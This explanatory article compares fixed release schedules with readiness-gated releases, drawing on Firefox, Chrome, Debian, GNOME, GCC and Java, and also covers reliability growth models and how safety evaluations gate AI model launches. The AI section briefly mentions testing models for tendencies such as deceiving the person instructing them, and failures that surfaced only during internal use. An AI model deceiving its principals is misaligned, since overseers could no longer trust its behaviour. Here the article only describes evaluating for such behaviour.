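# Fixed release schedules, readiness-gated releases and safety evaluation

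## What a release policy fixes and what it leaves free

A software release is a version of a program that its developers give to users, and a release policy is their rule for deciding when to release one. Under a fixed release schedule, also called time-based release or fixed cadence, they set the dates in advance and ship whatever is finished by then. Under a readiness gate, they ship only when the version meets stated conditions, whatever the date. In the older literature, the usual condition is that a chosen set of features is complete, and such a release is called feature-gated. A gate can also require that no serious fault remains open, or impose a soak time, which is a minimum period in which the finished version runs in testing, or with a limited group of users, before everyone gets it. Companies that launch AI models face the same choice, and their conditions include tests for dangerous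 behaviour.

### Date, content and quality

A release can vary in its date, its content (the features and changes it includes) and its quality. For release policy, the most informative measure of quality is defect escapes, which are faults that testing misses and users are the first to encounter.

A team cannot freely choose a release's date, scope and quality all at once. The consultant Scott Ambler made the familiar argument for this in a March 2003 column for the magazine *Software Development*, hosted on the programming website Dr. Dobb's. He wrote that when managers fix schedule, budget and scope together, developers have no room to adjust to changes, so quality suffers. He advised fixing either the date or the scope and accepting some leeway in the other. Money and staff can also vary, but adding more seldom rescues a late release. Jeffries, in *Scope, Quality, Resources, Time*, thinks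 that adding people only rarely shortens a project, and that overtime lowers quality and leaves the project late anyway.

If the team stays roughly the same size, a fixed date should make the content vary, and a feature gate should make the date vary. Under a fixed date, developers postpone unfinished features or ship their code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns a feature off without removing its code. If managers fix both the date and the feature list, testers get less time or the team ships faults it knows about. A fixed date therefore protects quality only if developers actually postpone unfinished features or turn them off.

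It also has to be possible to leave out part of the planned work. Beck, in *Better/Sooner/Cheaper/More*, compares software to a dinner. There has to be a main course, but if the cook burns the soup, the guests do without soup. An order for 100 posters has no part that can be left out. Beck, Ambler and Jeffries all write from experience and offer no measurements. The trade-off they describe applies to a team that is already working about as well as it can. A badly organised team may be able to improve both date and quality, which is more or less what the advocates of fixed schedules say happened to them.

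### Date, cycle length and strictness are separate choices

Cycle length, the time between two successive releases, is separate from whether the release date is fixed. A project can publish once a year on a date known long in advance, or every few weeks with no promised date. The two are easy to confuse because projects often change both at once, as the web browser Firefox did in 2011. *Quality Improvement in Volunteer Free and Open Source Software Projects* (Michlmayr, 2007) describes how the office suite OpenOffice.org replaced its 18-month cycle with a three-month one after a long-delayed version in October 2005. About a year later, its release committee proposed keeping the fixed schedule but lengthening the interval to six months, partly because the short cycle put too much pressure on the testers.

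The third choice is how strict to make the gate. Fedora, a free operating system built around the Linux kernel, plans a release every six months, but the project's rules delay the whole release by a week if it fails written criteria. The project can loosen that gate without changing the schedule. Fedora's *QA:SOP blocker bug process* lets the team make an exception for a fault proposed as release-blocking five days or fewer before the decision meeting.

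The programming language Java moved from readiness-gated releases to a fixed schedule. Until 2017, each version centred on a few large features and its managers adjusted the schedule to fit them; Mark Reinhold then proposed releasing a version every six months instead (InfoQ, 2017). The table sets Java and Fedora beside three open-source projects from Michlmayr's thesis. In the GCC row, a regression is a fault in something that worked in an earlier version.

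| Project and period | Is the date fixed? | Cycle length | Condition for release | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, up to 2017 | No | Irregular | A few major features are complete | Date |
| Java, after version 9 | Yes | Six months | The scheduled date arrives | Content |
| GNOME desktop, from September 2004 | Yes | Six months | Features unready at the cut-off come out | Content |
| Linux kernel, from August 2005 | Only for new features, which must arrive in a two-week window | Roughly two to four months | Developers spend the rest of the cycle fixing faults | Content, then date |
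| GCC compiler, 2001 to 2006 | On paper | Six months planned, three to twelve in practice | At most 100 known regressions before final preparations begin | Date |
| Fedora | Yes, with slips of a week at a time | Six months | Written release criteria | Content, then date |

GCC had both a release timetable and a limit of 100 regressions, and it missed the timetable partly because of the limit. Its release manager also admitted in January 2007 that he had lacked the time to push other developers towards a release. Critics argued that the limit was the wrong measure because it counted regressions that earlier releases already contained.

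### Why volunteer projects moved to calendars

Many open-source projects used to follow the motto "release when it's ready". Martin Michlmayr, a former leader of the volunteer-assembled free operating system Debian, gives the fullest account of why some of them gave it up. For *Release Management in Free Software Projects*, Michlmayr, Hunt and Probert (2007) interviewed twenty developers from different projects over three days at a conference. Michlmayr then examined seven large projects for his thesis: Debian, GCC, GNOME, the Linux kernel, OpenOffice.org, the web publishing system Plone, and X.org, which provides the graphical display on Linux. *Time-Based Release Management in Free/Open Source (FOSS) Projects* (Fitzgerald and Michlmayr, 2011) reports on both rounds of interviews, the second of which covered at least three experts from each of the seven projects.

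The interviewees described how delays led to further delays. Before a release, a project would freeze, meaning it stopped accepting new features and turned to fixing faults, a stage called stabilisation. Nobody knew when the next release would come, and a developer who missed one might wait years for another, so when the release manager suddenly announced a freeze, everyone hurried to get half-finished work in. A Linux developer called it "a thundering herd of patches". The extra changes needed testing, which delayed the release and gave people time to add still more. Murray Cumming of GNOME remembered working towards "a deadline which is constantly moving away from you". Debian announced version 3.1 for December 2003 but didn't release it until June 2005.

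Delays also weakened testing. As the development version diverged from the last stable one, fewer users were willing to try it, and those who stayed on the old version reported faults that developers had often already fixed. Companies that packaged the software could not plan around an unknown date, so they patched old versions for their own customers or shipped unfinished ones. Novell, for instance, shipped a product based on snapshots OpenOffice.org had made three months before version 2.0 was ready.

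A calendar weakens the loop by making a missed release matter less. "For developers, regular releases are like trains," said Joe Buck of GCC, meaning that another will be along soon. A fixed schedule in which unfinished work waits for the next release is accordingly known as a release train. In Cumming's example of a six-month cycle, if the release manager takes a feature out one month before a release, its author can put it back into the development version a month later, and users get it seven months after it was removed. That wait is tolerable, and people argue less about it.

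Fixed release dates also had an advantage in volunteer projects that they might not have in a company. A release manager who cannot assign work cannot promise that anyone will finish a given feature, so a plan made of features is, as Havoc Pennington of GNOME put it, "just a wish list". Such a project can plan around a date instead. Translators, for example, can start once the schedule forbids further changes to on-screen text, without asking the release manager every week whether they can begin.

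Fitzgerald and Michlmayr name four conditions for a fixed release schedule to work. The project must produce enough changes in each cycle to be worth releasing, distribution must be cheap, no release may depend on a particular feature, and the code must be modular enough for developers to remove or replace a defective part. X.org split its large code base into modules in the same release in which it adopted a fixed schedule. Afterwards, if one component was late, the release manager could ship its previous stable version.

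The interviewees reported less frustration, quicker feedback from users, more cooperation with the packaging companies and less work for the release manager. The record on punctuality was mixed. GNOME's early versions had come out 10 to 15 months apart. The first three on the new schedule took seven months each, and from September 2004 to March 2007 GNOME released a version every six months. Debian and X.org missed their targets for the end of 2006, X.org by about three months. Still, Michlmayr judged the change an improvement in every case.

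The studies are weak evidence about quality, in the sense of escaped defects, and only partly because they rely on interviews. Michlmayr chose the seven projects because they had already moved to a calendar or were moving to one, so his sample could not include a project that had tried it and gone back. The people he interviewed were mostly the ones who ran the releases, and some also commented on drafts. Cumming read the thesis before publication and wrote, in *Martin Michlmayr's research on time-based releases*, that it "confirms what I believe to be true". No one counted faults before and after the change. Fitzgerald and Michlmayr left the measurement of motivation, code contributions and the quality of feedback to later work. Reinhold wrote in *Moving Java Forward Even Faster* (2021) that Java's new model had delivered eight "high-quality" releases in four years, but he had proposed the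 model, so this too is the judgment of someone involved.

The projects also changed other things at the same time, which makes it hard to separate the causes. Debian replaced a single release manager with a team, Plone began to review proposals for new features, and OpenOffice.org cut its cycle to a sixth of its former length. The thesis reports that Fedora had to add about 419,000 lines of its own to version 2.4.22 of the Linux kernel but only about 28,000 to version 2.6.5. A fixed date cannot explain this drop, because the Linux developers did not introduce their two-week deadline for new features until August 2005, with version 2.6.13. The drop came when they stopped keeping new work in a separate development series for years at a time, so it may well be an effect of faster delivery. Faster delivery also had a drawback, since the developers reported that regressions between versions had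 become more frequent.

The most serious difficulty is that the fixed schedules Michlmayr studied seldom replaced a readiness gate in the strict sense. The projects had followed a policy of "release when it's ready", but nobody had written down what ready meant. Michlmayr traces their old troubles to a lack of planning, and he found that the decision to begin a release usually rested on the release manager's judgement rather than on criteria that everyone knew. His interviews provide good evidence that a published schedule works better than improvisation in a large volunteer project, but little evidence about how it compares with a clear and well-enforced gate.

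### How an AI model reaches users

An AI developer first trains a neural network on huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Further rounds of training, known as post-training, make it better at following instructions and carrying out tasks. Along the way, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. If testers had an early checkpoint, their results may not hold for the version that users eventually get.

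Safety evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the person giving it instructions. They also test whether its safeguards work. Safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the company may assess risk during development, before launch or after deployment, and it draws on outside research, expert advice and incident reports as well as tests.

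The results can then inform a readiness gate. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards are needed, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Deciding whether the risks have been sufficiently reduced takes considerable judgement, so how strict the gate is depends heavily on the people who apply it.

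Developers often deploy a model internally, to their own staff and systems, before they release it to the public, and this can serve as a further test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. In software terms, these failures were defect escapes, though they reached employees rather than customers.

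The comparison with ordinary software is weaker here, because a faulty word processor does little harm outside the office before it is released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The *Preparedness Framework* already asked for safeguards during development once a model reached its higher, "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company planned to deploy it. A developer therefore has to decide where to put its gates, which could come before public launch, before staff get access, or before further training.

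At public launch, the developer makes the model available to customers, sometimes starting with a limited group, and usually publishes a safety report describing the evaluations and safeguards. The report may need updating later because developers keep changing models after launch. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and that it must revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new connections to other software raise the risk.

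## How a release train leaves on time

Mozilla had been releasing major versions of Firefox about a year apart, and it was losing users to Google's Chrome, which released a new version every six weeks. In March 2011, Mozilla switched to a six-week release train and had to decide what would happen to work that wasn't ready by the release date. *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2014) describes the new process, though it mainly examines how the change affected crashes and bugs.

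### One change, four channels

Mozilla began to offer four versions of Firefox at once, each through its own channel. Nightly contained the newest code and had roughly 100,000 users, mostly people who worked on the browser. Aurora had about a million, including web and add-on developers. Beta had about ten million testers, and the ordinary public release had more than 100 million users. Every six weeks, each version moved up one channel.

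Suppose a developer added a new download panel on the first day of a cycle under Mozilla's release process. Automated tests ran when the code went in, and Nightly users then had the panel for six weeks. On day 42 the whole version moved to Aurora. If the panel still needed work, the developers switched it off there and tried again at the next move, six weeks later. If it was ready, Aurora's users tried it until day 84. It then went to Beta if managers had scheduled it for the coming release, and it reached the public on day 126.

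Versions came out six weeks apart, but each one therefore took at least eighteen weeks, not counting planning and design. An individual change could ship in twelve weeks if a developer got it into Nightly on the last day before the code moved to Aurora, because it then had only Aurora and Beta to go through.

Mozilla could release so often because it worked on several versions at once. When Firefox 5 came out, version 6 was in Beta, version 7 in Aurora and version 8 in Nightly. Developers could keep adding features to Nightly while the older versions stabilized in the other channels, so Mozilla did not need the long freezes of the volunteer projects.

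The tenfold increase in users from one channel to the next helped expose rare faults before they reached everyone. A crash that affects one user in a million would probably hit nobody on Nightly, but about one person on Aurora and ten on Beta. This assumes that testers' computers and habits resemble the public's, which is doubtful for Aurora's web developers. Firefox in every channel included a tool that sent Mozilla a report after a crash. A server grouped similar reports, and testers opened bug reports for the most frequent crashes. Mozilla could still publish an unscheduled release for critical security or stability problems.

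### Switching off unfinished work

Mozilla uses feature flags, which it calls preferences, to keep an unready feature from delaying everything else. Its *Pocket Guide* for new contributors describes several uses. Developers can build a feature over several cycles without showing it to users, or leave it on in Beta and off in the public release. If a problem turns up late, they can turn the feature off quickly. Mozilla can also change the setting remotely for chosen groups of users, without sending them a new version of Firefox.

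A flag spares developers the work of taking code out and putting it back later, by which time the code around it may have changed. But it only protects users from code that checks the flag. If the developer of the download panel also rewrote the part of Firefox that saves files, everyone would be running the rewritten part, whether or not they could see the panel. (Parts of an AI model are harder still to hold back, since its abilities do not sit in separate pieces of code.)

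When a flag isn't enough, developers can revert the change, restoring the earlier code. Mozilla's release managers now do this fairly readily. In VanderMeulen (2026), *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149*, they committed to reverting any patch that would delay a version's first Beta build.

### What it costs to miss a train

A developer deciding whether to hold a feature back has to weigh a certain wait against a possible fault. The following calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Let v be the cost of each day that users go without the feature, and L the number of days until the next release. Let p be the probability that the feature has a serious fault, and D the damage if it ships with that fault. Waiting costs vL, and shipping now has an expected cost of pD. Holding back is cheaper when

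pD > vL, or equivalently p > vL/D.

If v is 1 and D is 1,000, the threshold is 42/1,000, or 4.2%, for a 42-day cycle, 1.4% for a 14-day cycle and 36.5% for a yearly one. A feature with a 10% chance of a serious fault should therefore go out under the yearly schedule but wait under the 42-day one.

The calculation assumes that the damage is the same whatever the cycle length. This is reasonable if the fault destroys users' files on the first day, or if the team would rush out a repair off schedule. But if the fault does d of damage per day and users must put up with it until the next scheduled release, then D equals dL. The L cancels and the threshold is v/d for any cycle length, so short cycles would give the developer no extra reason to wait.

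The example also assumes that an extra cycle is sure to remove the fault. If testers would find it only half the time, waiting prevents half as much damage and the six-week threshold doubles to 8.4%. A shorter cycle may give them less chance of finding it. Developers rarely know p precisely, and they may care more about the delay, which affects them directly, than about harm to users. A feature can be worth far more on one date than another, for instance if the company has already advertised it.

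### The rush before the cut-off

Developers still hurry to catch a train, even though missing one has such minor consequences. Rahman and Rigby (2015), in *Release Stabilization on Linux and Chrome*, found a rush before stabilisation in both projects, although both released often and regularly. The stabilisation period could vary in length by up to ten days, which is a lot for Chrome's six-week release cycle at the time.

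They also found that small teams controlled the stabilisation work and that the original developers did little of the reworking. This may partly explain the rush, because a developer who gets a change in at the last minute leaves much of the tidying-up to somebody else. The two projects reverted few changes, although the theory of release trains recommends removing code that isn't ready.

In Modern Perl Books' *Taming the The Great Stampede* (2011), a developer recalls that Parrot, software for running programs written in various languages, had a "big stampede" at the end of every six-month release cycle, and still had one after the cycle was shortened to three months. The developer thought a week or two worked best for a full-time team, because people will happily delay a change by a week to polish it but will accept a delay of about a month at most. If that is right, a six-week train is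 still too slow to remove the temptation to rush changes in.

A cut-off can also make developers too cautious. Firefox used to have a "soft freeze" at the end of each Nightly cycle. According to VanderMeulen, developers came to treat it much more strictly than Mozilla intended, and because they were unsure when it began and ended, they hesitated to submit patches late in one cycle and early in the next. Mozilla dropped the soft freeze with Firefox 149 but kept other deadlines. In the current two-week cycle, developers have until the Friday six days before the move to Beta to add risky patches or switch on new features.

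### Patches that skip a stage

When a fix cannot wait for the next train, developers can ask for an uplift, which means copying the patch from a newer version into an older one that is closer to release. When releases came every six weeks, a patch got six weeks less testing for each channel it skipped.

*An Empirical Study of Patch Uplift in Rapid Release Development Pipelines*, by Castelluccio, An and Khomh, examined 7,267 uplift requests made between September 2014 and August 2016 at Mozilla, where Castelluccio worked. Of these, 4,368 were for Aurora, 2,614 for Beta and 285 for the public release. A release manager other than the code's reviewer accepted or refused each request. The rules were stricter for channels closer to the public release. Aurora took no new features or massive rewrites. Beta patches should already have been verified in an earlier channel, and the public release mainly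 took fixes for frequent crashes, security holes and failures with a very broad impact.

The researchers identified faulty uplifts by tracing the lines corrected in later bug fixes back to the patches that had last changed them. By this measure, 8.8% of uplifts to Aurora, 8.3% to Beta and 7.9% to the public release introduced a new fault. In a sample of faulty uplifts they checked by hand, 37.5% of those to Beta had caused something worse than the original problem, but none of those to the public release had. Faulty patches tended to be larger. In Beta, their median size was 141 lines, compared with 32 for patches that caused no fault.

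About one uplift in twelve went wrong, but skipping a channel wasn't necessarily the cause. Many uplifts repaired crashes or security holes, and developers may have written them in a hurry, but release managers also picked patches they thought were safe. Isolating the effect of the lost testing would require comparing uplifts with similar patches that had gone through every channel. The researchers judged that more extensive testing might have prevented 25% of the Beta regressions and 30% of those in the public release, because the faults were reproducible and affected widely used features, or had shown up in Mozilla's automatic usage data. This implies that most of the regressions would have been hard to catch even with more time.

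Uplifts also used up testing time because patches written for Nightly sometimes failed to build or broke tests when developers applied them to older code. Developers found this out only after a manager had approved the uplift, and they lost about four days on average in Aurora and three in Beta. Castelluccio and colleagues proposed trying out each uplift automatically as soon as somebody requested it.

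### Finished fixes that wait

The pipeline holds back good work along with bad. *An Empirical Study of Delays in the Integration of Addressed Issues* (2014) followed 20,995 completed fixes and features in three projects. In Firefox, 98% of the completed work missed at least one release. In ArgoUML, a program for drawing software diagrams, 34% did.

Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues found in *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay* that 89% of Firefox fixes skipped two releases. This is mostly a consequence of having four channels rather than a serious failure, because two earlier versions reach the public while a fix passes through Nightly, Aurora and Beta. A developer of Eclipse, a programming tool, pointed out to them that skipping two six-week releases takes less than three months, which can be a shorter wait than for the next release of a project on a six-month cycle.

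Days are therefore a better measure. Da Costa and colleagues compared 34,673 issues from Firefox's old cycle with 37,441 from the new one, measuring the time from the completed fix to the release that contained it. The median was 54 days under the old system and 104 under the new. (Their abstract gives the difference as 57 days, not 50.) The new timetable alone would produce a median close to 104 days, because a fix that enters Nightly at a random moment in the cycle waits between 84 and 126 days, with a midpoint of 105.

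Firefox delivered fixes sooner when its major versions were yearly because it also published many minor releases between them, 104 against 7 major versions in the period studied. Fixes that went into a minor release waited a median of 25 days. Counting major and minor releases together, the typical interval was 40 days before the change and 42 after it, so Firefox was releasing about as often as before. The new cycle was faster only when compared with the old major releases alone. The change therefore probably helped people waiting for a new feature, but it may not have helped those waiting for an urgent fix.

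Waiting times did become more predictable. Half of all fixes waited within 64 days of the median under the old system, compared with within 17 days under the new one. Developers also sorted and repaired problems a little faster, but the total time from report to released fix barely changed.

This is a before-and-after comparison of one project, and its record-keeping improved between the two periods. The researchers could link 77% of the old change records to a particular issue, but 97% of the new ones. Of the 14 Firefox developers who responded when shown the result, six agreed that it matched their experience and five did not. One who agreed thought that developers now kept features back to polish them, "since missing a release cycle isn't a big deal". If so, some of the extra waiting is what a release train is supposed to encourage.

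### Chrome and Firefox go to two weeks

Chrome shortened its release cycle from six weeks to four in 2021. Mozilla had announced a four-week cycle for Firefox in 2019. Kothari and Or (2019) argued in *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* that releases with fewer changes should be easier to integrate. Both browsers moved to two-week cycles in September 2026, Firefox with version 155 on September 1 and Chrome with version 153 a week later.

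In May 2026, Mozilla planned weekly minor releases of Firefox, known as dot releases, between the major ones it shipped every four weeks. Meehan (2026), in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, explained that finished fixes were waiting weeks to ship and that features that narrowly missed a major release had few other ways to reach users. But numerous dot releases make a schedule hard to follow, and Firefox 152 had as many as six, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). Mozilla therefore planned a major version every two weeks to replace many of them, a change it calls an experiment. Its July announcement, which Brinkmann (2026) quotes in *Mozilla moves Firefox to a 2-week release cycle in September*, adds that the change should reduce the pressure for uplifts, which move patches into an earlier release, and that "work that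 is not ready should not be rushed".

Google gave somewhat different reasons. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*, wrote that smaller releases would cause less disruption and make faults easier to track down. By September, in *Fresher features, faster fixes* (2026), they were putting more weight on security. Automated AI tools and outside reports were producing more patches, they wrote, and Google wanted to shorten the time between a fix appearing in Chrome's public code and users receiving it. In that time, an attacker can read the fix and work out how to exploit browsers that don't have it yet. This is a good argument for speed in general, but Chrome has had weekly security updates since 2023, so it is less clear how much a two-week cycle for major versions adds. Google said it was confident that stability would not suffer, citing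 "recent process enhancements", but published no measurements with the announcement.

Halving the interval did not halve the time for testing. The table shows how long each version spent between leaving the main development code and reaching the public, according to Google's and Mozilla's published schedules.

| Version and schedule | Interval between versions | From leaving the main code to public release |
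|---|---|---|
| Firefox, from 2011 | 6 weeks | 84 days |
| Firefox 154, August 2026 | 4 weeks | 29 days |
| Firefox 157, September 2026 | 2 weeks | 19 days |
| Chrome 153, as first planned | 4 weeks | 29 days |
| Chrome 153, as rescheduled | 2 weeks | 22 days |

Both browsers lost between a quarter and a third of this period, because successive versions now overlap more. Chrome lost more than half of the time between the start of beta testing and the day Google cuts the stable version, the copy it prepares for the public. That gap fell from 13 days to six. Testers can still report faults after the cut, but Google then has to add the repairs to a version it has already cut.

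Firefox now has three channels instead of four. A version spends two weeks in Nightly and two in Beta, and Mozilla releases it five days later, so a change reaches the public 19 to 33 days after it enters Nightly. Mozilla offers the new version to 25% of users on a Tuesday and to everyone that Thursday. A planned dot release follows a week after the first launch. Because the next train is so close, Mozilla has become stricter about uplifts. Before requesting one, developers should consider whether the fix can wait one cycle and whether they could switch the feature off instead.

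The shorter cycle makes more work for some people outside the development teams. Support questions typically rise by 30% in the first ten days after a Firefox release, so the volunteers who answer them may now get only four quieter days in each fortnight. Mozilla acknowledges that burnout is a risk. Translators now have at least two weeks to translate new text before a release, down from three. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Changes and Localization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a flag would hide a new feature in a given language until its translation was available.

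So far Mozilla has kept to the timetable, releasing Firefox 160 on November 10 and 161 on November 24. It still needs dot releases, and *161.0.1 Firefox Release* (2026), dated December 2, fixed a fault that could make some updates fail on Apple computers and leave the browser closed. Organisations that cannot keep up with updates every two weeks can use slower editions. Chrome's slower edition gets a new major version every eight weeks and Firefox's gets one every year, with security fixes in between.

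## How a readiness gate decides that testing is finished

Debian publishes a new version of its operating system about every two years but, unlike Mozilla, does not promise the date far in advance. Debian's list of releases gives version 14 a code name, Forky, but no release date. The release managers judge whether a version is ready by its exit criteria, the conditions it must meet before testing can end.

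### Who writes the criteria and who can waive them

Each of Debian's thousands of packages holds a program or part of one and has a maintainer. The main exit criterion is that no package in the release may have a release-critical bug. Debian's *Release Critical Issues for trixie*, the list for version 13, describes three severities of these bugs. A critical bug breaks unrelated software, causes serious data loss or opens a security hole on any system where the package is installed. A grave bug makes the package itself mostly unusable, loses data or exposes its users' accounts. A serious bug breaks one of Debian's rules or, in the maintainer's opinion, makes the package unfit for release. Some of the rules concern things that few users would notice, such as which directory a file belongs in.

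Suppose someone reports that a mail program deletes messages. According to Debian's *Policies Overview*, the maintainer has to fix the bug, or it will either delay the release or cause the package to be dropped from it. Debian's software automatically removes most faulty packages after a warning, along with any packages that depend on them. It exempts key packages, so a bug in one of those can delay the whole release. Tagging a bug report "trixie-ignore" lets the release go ahead despite the bug, but only a release manager may authorise this.

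The policy manual determines which bugs are serious, as Whitton (2025) explained on a Debian mailing list, and the Release Team decides which of those count against a particular release. The team can also change its mind late. In July 2025, about three weeks before version 13 came out, it asked for the removal of some packages of offensive quotations. One developer objected that the problem obviously wasn't release-critical if nobody had noticed it for 22 years. Lucas (2025) quoted the team's formal powers in reply, whose wording had not changed since 2013, and pointed to the clause in Debian's constitution that lets the developers overrule the team.

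The team made a larger change in May 2026, about halfway through the cycle for version 14. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced that packages must be reproducible, meaning that anyone who rebuilds a package from its source code should get the same file that Debian ships. The rule blocks new packages that fail and existing packages that get worse. It does not block old packages that never passed, which avoids the complaint about GCC's limit on regressions. Gevers said in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions, and that maintainers who wanted one should explain why they could not fix the problem.

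### The freeze

Debian's maintainers upload new versions of packages to a collection called unstable. Debian's software copies each version into a second collection, called testing, after a short soak time of two, five or ten days, depending on the version's urgency. It does this only if nobody has reported a new release-critical bug and the automated tests still pass. Testing eventually becomes the new stable release.

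Before that happens, Debian tightens the rules in stages. Debian's freeze policy for version 13 set dates for the first three stages and none for the last:

- From March 15, 2025, maintainers could not start changes that would force changes in many other packages, or alter the tools that build packages.
- From April 15, they were supposed to make only small fixes. Every package waited at least ten days, and no package outside testing could enter it.
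- From May 15, the Release Team had to approve each change to a key package or to a package without proper automated tests. Other packages waited 20 days.
- In the full freeze, the team had to approve every change. The policy promised at least 14 days' notice of this stage.

Gevers (2025) reported in *Bits from the Debian Release Team* that the third stage began two days late. In July, when a user asked for a rough release date, a developer replied that the version "will be released when it is ready" (Mechtilde, 2025). On July 14, Emilio Pozuelo Monfort asked the other teams about six possible dates between July 26 and August 10, assuming nothing serious turned up. Andy (2025) replied that two people would be away on August 2 and 3. So the date depended on people's availability as well as on the bugs. Two days later, Debian's public counter showed 149 release-critical bugs (OSTechNix, 2025).

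On July 19, the team set the full freeze for July 27 and the release for August 9, which gave maintainers eight days' notice of the freeze instead of 14. In the announcement, which craigevil copied to a Linux forum, the team said this was shorter than it wanted, "but we don't want to delay the release". Version 13 came out on August 9.

### Debian's delays and the dated freeze

Debian's first releases were six months apart. By version 3.1 the interval had grown to 35 months, according to *Debian*, a case study on Michlmayr's website. Debian introduced the testing collection in December 2000, partly to shorten freezes, but the next freeze began on July 1, 2001 and lasted over a year. Debian's *A Detailed History* attributes its length to problems with the installer, the addition of cryptographic software and changes to the archive.

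The next four versions all missed their target dates:

| Version | Target | Released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (Sarge) | December 1, 2003 | June 6, 2005 | 18 months |
| 4.0 (Etch) | December 4, 2006 | April 8, 2007 | 4 months |
| 5.0 (Lenny) | September 2008 | February 14, 2009 | 5 months |
| 6.0 (Squeeze) | Spring 2010 | February 6, 2011 | About 9 months |

A month after Sarge came out, one of the release managers promised the next version for December 2006 (Barth, 2005, in *Debian release process*). In October 2006, Debian had about 250 release-critical bugs, and the team wanted no more than 80 before it began the full freeze. Barth (2006), in *Debian etch freeze to be delayed*, argued that freezing too early would probably delay the release further, because people would review packages instead of fixing bugs. Some developers also contributed to the delay by doing less work because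 they objected to a scheme that paid Barth and another release manager, according to eWeek's *Disgruntled Debian Developers Delay Etch* (2006).

In July 2009, Debian decided to set a date for each freeze but not for the release. Freezes would begin in December of every odd-numbered year, and releases would follow in the first half of the next year. Debian (2009) expected this to help developers plan disruptive changes and to shorten the freezes. One developer asked whether Debian would now release "when it's time" instead of "when it's ready" (Pop, 2009), but the release still had to wait for bugs to be fixed.

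Critical bugs delayed even the freeze. Debian's first freeze under the plan was due in December 2009 but began in August 2010, with 554 critical bugs still open, according to Linux Journal's *Debian 6.0 on Track for December Release*. Every version since the plan was announced has come out in an odd year, although the plan called for even years.

Still, Debian's releases have become much more regular. According to the Debian Wiki, the intervals between releases since version 3.1 have all been between 665 and 818 days. The improvement began with Etch in 2007, two years before Debian adopted the dated freeze, so the freeze can't be the main reason. By then, the project had a release team, froze packages in stages and separated the goals that could hold up a release from those that could wait. Any of these may have helped.

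It is less clear whether the freezes themselves became shorter. The wiki lists freezes of 308 days for version 7 and 116 days for version 13, but it also lists 34 days for Sarge, which was frozen for over a year according to Michlmayr's case study. The two figures for Sarge evidently start from different stages.

### When another day of testing stops paying

Debian's criterion counts known, unfixed bugs. A version could meet it because people had stopped looking for bugs, so the count alone is not enough to decide how long to test. Software reliability growth models use the faults found so far to estimate how many remain and how quickly further testing would find them.

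The best-known of these models is due to Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto, who were also the first to use one to work out the best time to release, according to Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*. Suppose a program starts with a faults, and testers find a constant fraction b of the remaining ones each day. If m(T) is the expected number found by day T, then

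dm/dT = b(a − m), which gives m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT)).

The number left is a·e^(−bT). Let c1 be the cost of fixing a fault before release, c2 the higher cost of fixing it afterwards, and c3 the cost of a day's testing. If people use the program long enough to run into every remaining fault, the total expected cost is

C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·(a − m(T)) + c3·T.

One more day of testing finds about ab·e^(−bT) faults and saves c2 − c1 on each. It is worth doing as long as the saving exceeds c3, so the cheapest release time is

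T* = (1/b)·ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3).

For an invented program with a = 100, b = 0.05, c2 − c1 = 20 and c3 = 5, the logarithm is ln 20, or about 3, so the best time to release is day 60, with five faults left. If testing stops at day 30 because of a fixed schedule, about 22 are left. Excluding c1, which the team pays for every fault in any case, the cost is about 400 at day 60, 596 at day 30 and 472 at day 90. In this example, releasing a month early costs considerably more than releasing a month late.

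The number of faults left at the best time to stop testing is c3/(b(c2 − c1)), which does not depend on a. If the program had started with 200 faults, the team should test until day 74 and would again leave five. If it stopped on a fixed date, day 30, it would leave 45. In the model, the main argument for a readiness gate is that a program that starts with more faults should be tested for longer.

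But the formula can support an early date. Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, note that c3 can include the cost of being late. If each day's delay costs another 15, c3 rises to 20 and the best release time falls to day 32, with 20 faults left. The date in the first example would then be nearly right. If delay costs enough, the best choice under the formula is not to test at all.

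### Where the model's assumptions fail

The detection rate b is unlikely to stay constant, because testers find the easy faults first. Suppose 90 of the 100 faults have a rate of 0.05 and the other ten have a rate of 0.005. By day 60, about 12 faults remain instead of five, and most of them are hard to find. The rate also changes when testers leave or try new methods.

Nor are faults independent, as the researcher Mitsuru Ohba pointed out. If a program crashes when it opens a file, nobody can find out what is wrong with the editing until someone fixes the crash. Ohba's alternative is an S-shaped curve, in which discoveries start slowly, speed up and then tail off:

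m(T) = n(1 − (1 + φT)e^(−φT)).

Here n is the number of faults and φ determines how quickly testing finds them. With n = 100 and φ = 0.05, about 56 faults remain at day 30 and 20 at day 60. A team that saw few faults in the first week might wrongly conclude that the program had few left.

The model also assumes that developers remove each fault as soon as testers find it and add no new ones. Debian's hundreds of open bugs show that the first assumption can be far from true. The second may matter less. Castelluccio and colleagues found that about one in twelve of Mozilla's uplifted patches caused a new fault. If fixes in the worked example caused new faults at that rate, about 6.4 faults would remain at day 60 instead of five. This figure is rough because uplifts aren't typical fixes.

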